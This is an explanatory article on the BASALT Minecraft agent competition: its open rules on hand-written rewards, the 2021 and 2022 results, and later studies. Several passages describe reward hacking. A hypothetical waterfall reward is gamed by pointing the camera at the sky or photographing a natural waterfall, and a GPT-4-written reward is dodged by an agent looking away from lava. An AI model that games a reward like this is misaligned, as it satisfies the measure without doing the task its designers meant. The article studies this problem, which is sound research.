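Researchers still use the BASALT tasks. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Mirror on all four. Its design is close to the first two steps of the 2021 sketch. One network generates a short video of what should happen next, and another chooses actions to make it happen. The video network learned from recordings of people playing, without data on which keys they had pressed. The action network learned from the results of its own key presses as it tried to follow the generated videos, using five hours of game time in total per task.

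They compared Mirror with other agents in 11 worlds from the 2022 competition. These included four general-purpose Minecraft models that take instructions in words.

| Task | Mirror | Four general-purpose models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 36–45% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No agent that had learned its behaviour built the pen or the house, so the organisers' tasks are not yet too easy for such agents. FindCave looks like the weakest of the four as a test of learning a goal. The general-purpose models found a cave in four or five of the 11 worlds even though, according to Ryu and colleagues, they struggled to follow the task descriptions. An agent can probably make much of the progress it needs just by exploring, as it can in Atari games.

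The waterfall result is impressive, but it leaves out the fuzzy part of the task, which is how beautiful the waterfall looks. The researchers used objective criteria to compare methods fairly. The agent only had to place the water and end the attempt with the waterfall in view.

General AI models still do poorly at Minecraft when they have to play as people do. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 29 tasks. The models worked from screenshots and used a keyboard and mouse while the game kept running. None completed any of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 17 points out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra came last, largely because it tended to stop early.

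Much of the difficulty was in seeing and acting. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 30.3 on eight survival tasks, and 98.9 when it had tools that described its surroundings in text and automated actions such as finding a path or collecting materials. In a separate run with these tools, and with the game paused while it thought, it defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The tools would break BASALT's rules because they reveal blocks that a player cannot see. Without such help, a model might be able to work out what a house in the village's style should look like but still be unable to build one.

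## Hand-written rewards were allowed: the rule, the reason and the results

Apart from banning agents from reading hidden facts out of Minecraft, BASALT's organisers placed almost no other limits on how people built them. The environments contained no reward function, but participants could write their own, script an agent's behaviour by hand, train it on demonstrations, or combine methods. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues called this a "no-holds-barred" approach, in contrast to MineRL Diamond's stricter rules. The rules for the second competition, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, expressly permitted hard-coded rules for moving the player and computer vision for spotting objects.

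### What participants could not use

Participants could use only the information that the environment gave the agent. In 2021 this was the screen image and, in every task except FindCave, other data such as the agent's inventory. On its competition page, AIcrowd gave two examples of forbidden simulator state: the distance to a tree and a list of the blocks around the agent.

The ban covered training as well as play. Otherwise a participant could have computed a reward from simulator state, trained an agent on it, and submitted the agent, which would need only the screen to play. The proposal's example is a signal for whether the agent is in a village. The simulator could supply this exactly, but a participant who wanted to reward an agent for reaching a village had to work out from the pixels whether it was in one.

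The organisers allowed hand-written rewards because they wanted to match the real world, where nobody restricts how designers build an AI system. But designers don't usually have a perfect simulator to consult. Someone building a kitchen robot, for example, can't look up the position of every cup and has to infer it from a camera.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked whether a participant could use the Minecraft engine to generate many pictures of trees, train a network on them to recognise trees, and build that network into the agent. An organiser said no. Participants were allowed to label pictures from the demonstrations by hand, and the winning teams in both years did a lot of this.

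To enforce the rules, the organisers required participants to submit their training code along with their agents. They deleted any file over 30 megabytes, which kept out large datasets and pre-trained models. They then read the code of the top entries and retrained those agents within the limits of four days of computation and ten hours of live human feedback, which participants could divide among the four tasks as they wished. The submitted agent's score still counted; the organisers retrained agents to catch anyone who had used simulator state and then submitted code with that use removed. In 2021 the retrained agents behaved similarly enough to the submitted ones that the organisers disqualified nobody.

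An organiser admitted that one kind of cheating would be hard to detect. A participant could use simulator state to find the best settings for a training method, then submit code containing only the settings. The organiser doubted that cheating this way was worth the effort. For research outside the competition, the organisers relied on people to follow the rules.

### Trying to write a reward for MakeWaterfall

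The following attempt to write a legal reward for MakeWaterfall is a hypothetical example, not a participant's. In 2021 the agent saw the world as a 64-by-64-pixel image, and its final view counted as its picture of the waterfall.

1. Reward the share of blue pixels in the picture. The agent points its camera at the sky and scores nearly 1.

2. Label some images by hand and train a detector that estimates the probability D that a picture contains a waterfall. Use D as the reward. The sky no longer works, but the agent can walk to a natural waterfall and photograph that. A better detector would not help, because the picture really does contain a waterfall.

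3. Check that the agent has poured its water. Pixels alone would require another detector, but the 2021 inventory data shows when a full bucket becomes an empty one. Let P be 1 if this has happened and 0 otherwise, and use P × D. The agent now empties its bucket into a hole and photographs the natural waterfall.

4. Add a bonus for height, since tall waterfalls tend to be more impressive. If the water fills H of the picture's 64 rows, the reward becomes

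$$P \times D \times \frac{H}{64}$$

The agent pours its water over a low ledge and moves the camera close. A two-block waterfall seen from three blocks away looks as tall as a twenty-block waterfall seen from thirty blocks away.

5. Ask people which pictures they prefer and train a reward model on their answers. This is much more promising, but the designer is no longer writing the reward by hand. It is learning from human feedback, which the organisers wanted to encourage.

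Access to simulator state would solve some of these problems by showing the waterfall's true height and which water came from the agent's bucket. But it would not show whether the waterfall is beautiful, and an agent rewarded only for height might pour its water off a bare pillar of cobblestone.

### Rewards written by GPT-4

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) similarly had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write reward functions for Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote each function as Python code, the researchers trained an agent on it, and GPT-4 then examined the agent's failed attempts and revised the code.

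In one task the agent had to find diamonds underground, where it often met lava. The first reward encouraged the agent to keep moving, so it paced back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to favour places the agent had not visited. The agent still died in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then looked up or down to keep the lava off the screen and could no longer explore properly. After GPT-4 restricted how far the agent could tilt its view, it learned to turn left or right and continue its search.

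These rewards had loopholes even though GPT-4 could use data that BASALT forbids, including the agent's position and its distance from the nearest visible block of each type. GPT-4 fixed the loopholes, and in a longer task that started on the surface, the agents obtained a diamond in 36.5 percent of attempts. This was easier because a program could check whether the agent had reached a diamond, so the researchers could give GPT-4 a list of failed attempts. A newer model would probably anticipate more loopholes, but for MakeWaterfall, the model or a person would still have to judge the pictures.

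### The argument over the open rules

The commenter who asked about the tree pictures also found BASALT less interesting than expected, because it allowed hand-written rewards and heuristics (behaviour that a programmer scripts). The commenter would have preferred to keep the tasks secret from the designers, so that agents had to learn them from demonstrations or a description.

An organiser replied that designers of real systems know the task in advance, and that the organisers did not want to ban anything such designers could do. Allowing hand-written rewards also tested the claim that they are hard to write. The organiser expected them to perform badly unless someone spent a very long time on them.

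The organiser was less sure about heuristics, and thought it plausible that the four tasks were simple enough to script even though real tasks are not. The organisers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks after thinking about how they would solve them by hand. For the rest, the organiser was willing to predict that heuristics would not suffice unless a designer put in so much work that it would have been quicker to build a system that learned from demonstrations. The commenter still thought scripts might be enough, and said a person could solve MakeWaterfall without machine learning, though with massive work.

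The two predictions need separate tests. To write a reward function, a programmer has to define success, and training then has to find behaviour that achieves it. A heuristic specifies the behaviour directly, so its programmer may never define success. A winning script is therefore evidence about the prediction for heuristics, but little evidence about the one for reward functions.

### The 2021 results

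The scores below are the normalised TrueSkill scores from the 2021 retrospective by Shah and colleagues, where zero is the average entry.

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

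KAIROS came first because of its waterfalls. On the other three tasks its average was slightly below zero. The team described its agent in Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. It made a waterfall as follows:

1. A network trained on the demonstrations walked the agent around the mountains.
2. When an image classifier detected that the agent was at the top of a mountain, a script stacked up extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
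3. The script looked down and poured the water.
4. It walked the agent forward, away from the waterfall.
5. It turned the agent round and threw the snowball that took the picture.

The team decided that a high waterfall seen from a distance would look good and scripted that, so it did not need a formula for a scenic picture.

The classifier took more work because the team had to label 81,888 images, marking features such as caves, animals and open ground. The ban on simulator state also kept the agent from looking up its own position, which it needed to find its way back to animals it had seen. The team estimated the position from the agent's key presses, adding 0.216 metres for each frame of walking. The estimate drifted whenever the agent got stuck behind an obstacle and kept pressing forward.

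To find out how much each part contributed, Goecks and colleagues had seven people make 268 comparisons between four kinds of play. On TrueSkill's ordinary scale, the full agent scored 25.5 for task performance, compared with 32.6 for human players and 20.3 for behavioural cloning. A version that explored at random instead of using the learned navigation scored 24.2. Goecks and colleagues called this version purely engineered, but it still used the trained classifier. The scripts and classifier seem to account for most of the improvement over behavioural cloning, although the uncertainty on each score was between 1.4 and 1.9.

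On MakeWaterfall, judges preferred the full agent to the human players in 70 percent of direct comparisons. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the human clips came from the competition's demonstrations, and Goecks and colleagues noted that those players were not always able or willing to do the task as described.

The team obsidian used no scripts and trained its agents purely by imitation, with IQ-Learn, a method that infers from demonstrations how good each action is in the long run. It also gave the agents a memory, which the organisers' baseline lacked. This helped the waterfall agent learn to stay nearby and end the attempt after pouring the water. The same method worked for all four tasks with only small changes, so obsidian came closest to the general-purpose approach the organisers had hoped for.

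NotYourRL intended to train a reward model on human preferences, but ran out of time to collect them. It generated the preferences with fixed rules instead:

- A clip of a human player is better than a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent is better than a clip of random play.
- A later clip is better than an earlier one, because most of the reward probably comes near the end.

The reward model learned to predict these preferences with over 80 percent accuracy on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted a version trained by imitation alone. An agent could learn to look less random from the team's rules, but the rules contained almost nothing about caves or waterfalls.

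None of the top teams used live human feedback. The organisers thought another round of judging might reorder the top three, so KAIROS's narrow lead is not good evidence that scripting beats imitation overall. Its lead on MakeWaterfall is much more convincing.

### The 2022 results

In 2022 the winner was clearer. The scores from Milani and colleagues include those of the two expert players.

| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Organisers' baseline | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
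|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| MakeWaterfall | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | 1.94 | 2.42 |
| Animal pen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| House | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | 2.17 | 2.43 |

GoUp divided each task into parts it could script and parts that needed machine learning. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's VPT model walked the agent around until a detector found the right place or animal, and scripts did most of the rest. The team trained its detectors on about 26,000 labelled images. For the house, it wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors, and used a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image to keep the agent facing the right way.

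UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the human player did next, until the two situations diverged. The third team, voggite, mainly improved on behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions. It also scripted some changes of behaviour, such as making the agent less likely to walk forward once it started building.

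GoUp's scripts still do well against newer agents. In 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror and GoUp's agent in the same 11 worlds. GoUp's agent built a house in 91 percent of them and an animal pen in 18 percent, while every agent that relied on learned behaviour scored zero on both. GoUp's agent also matched Mirror's 36 percent on MakeWaterfall, although Mirror reached 45 percent when the researchers trained part of it on recordings of people's key presses.

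The scripts were brittle, however. Ryu and colleagues saw the agent pour its water and then freeze because it was underwater. The 91 percent for houses is only the rate at which the agent passed an objective test. The judges in 2022 scored GoUp's houses at 1.11 and the experts' at about 2.3, so a house that passes such a test can still be much worse than a person's.

### How the predictions fared

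The prediction about heuristics was partly right. No agent came close to the experts in 2022, and both winners combined scripts with machine learning, so heuristics alone did not solve the tasks. The organiser also suggested that anyone who put enough work into heuristics would have done better to learn from demonstrations. That looks wrong for houses, since no learned agent in Ryu and colleagues' test could build one four years later. The commenter was right that scripts might work on MakeWaterfall, the task that won KAIROS the first competition.

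The results are much weaker evidence about hand-written rewards. None of the leading teams described training an agent on one, as one would expect if such rewards are hard to write. But there were other reasons to avoid them. Only about five teams in 2021 did more than modify or extend the organisers' baseline, so few tried anything ambitious. Goecks and colleagues also ruled out reinforcement learning partly because they had too little computing time. According to Ryu and colleagues, OpenAI used about 230,000 hours of play for the reinforcement learning stage of VPT. A participant limited to four days on one machine could fit in far less, so even a perfect reward function might have been useless.

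### Open rules and the competition's intent

The organisers liked that the open rules led to hardly any questions in 2021 about what participants could do, because any way of solving a task counted as progress. After GoUp's win, though, Milani and colleagues acknowledged that participants in competitions of this kind can usually find some way to place high on the leaderboard without meaningfully following the organisers' intent. Strict rules can prevent this, but then the organisers have to check compliance and keep explaining what is allowed.

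The organisers kept the rules open and offered separate prizes for research. In 2022, five advisers each chose a team to receive $1,000 after reading about its method and watching its agent. Two chose UniTeam, and two chose KABasalt, which was working on a reward model trained on human preferences. The fifth chose KAIROS, which had set aside its scripts to combine imitation with live human comparisons. KABasalt and KAIROS had followed the competition's intent closely, but they scored −0.38 and −0.36, both below the organisers' baseline.

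Milani and colleagues recommended that future organisers also supply a wider range of starting code, so that participants could see what kind of solution was wanted and build on it. But the prize money encouraged other kinds of solution. First place was worth $7,000 in 2022, while an adviser's vote was worth $1,000, and KAIROS had won $5,500 the year before with its scripted waterfalls.
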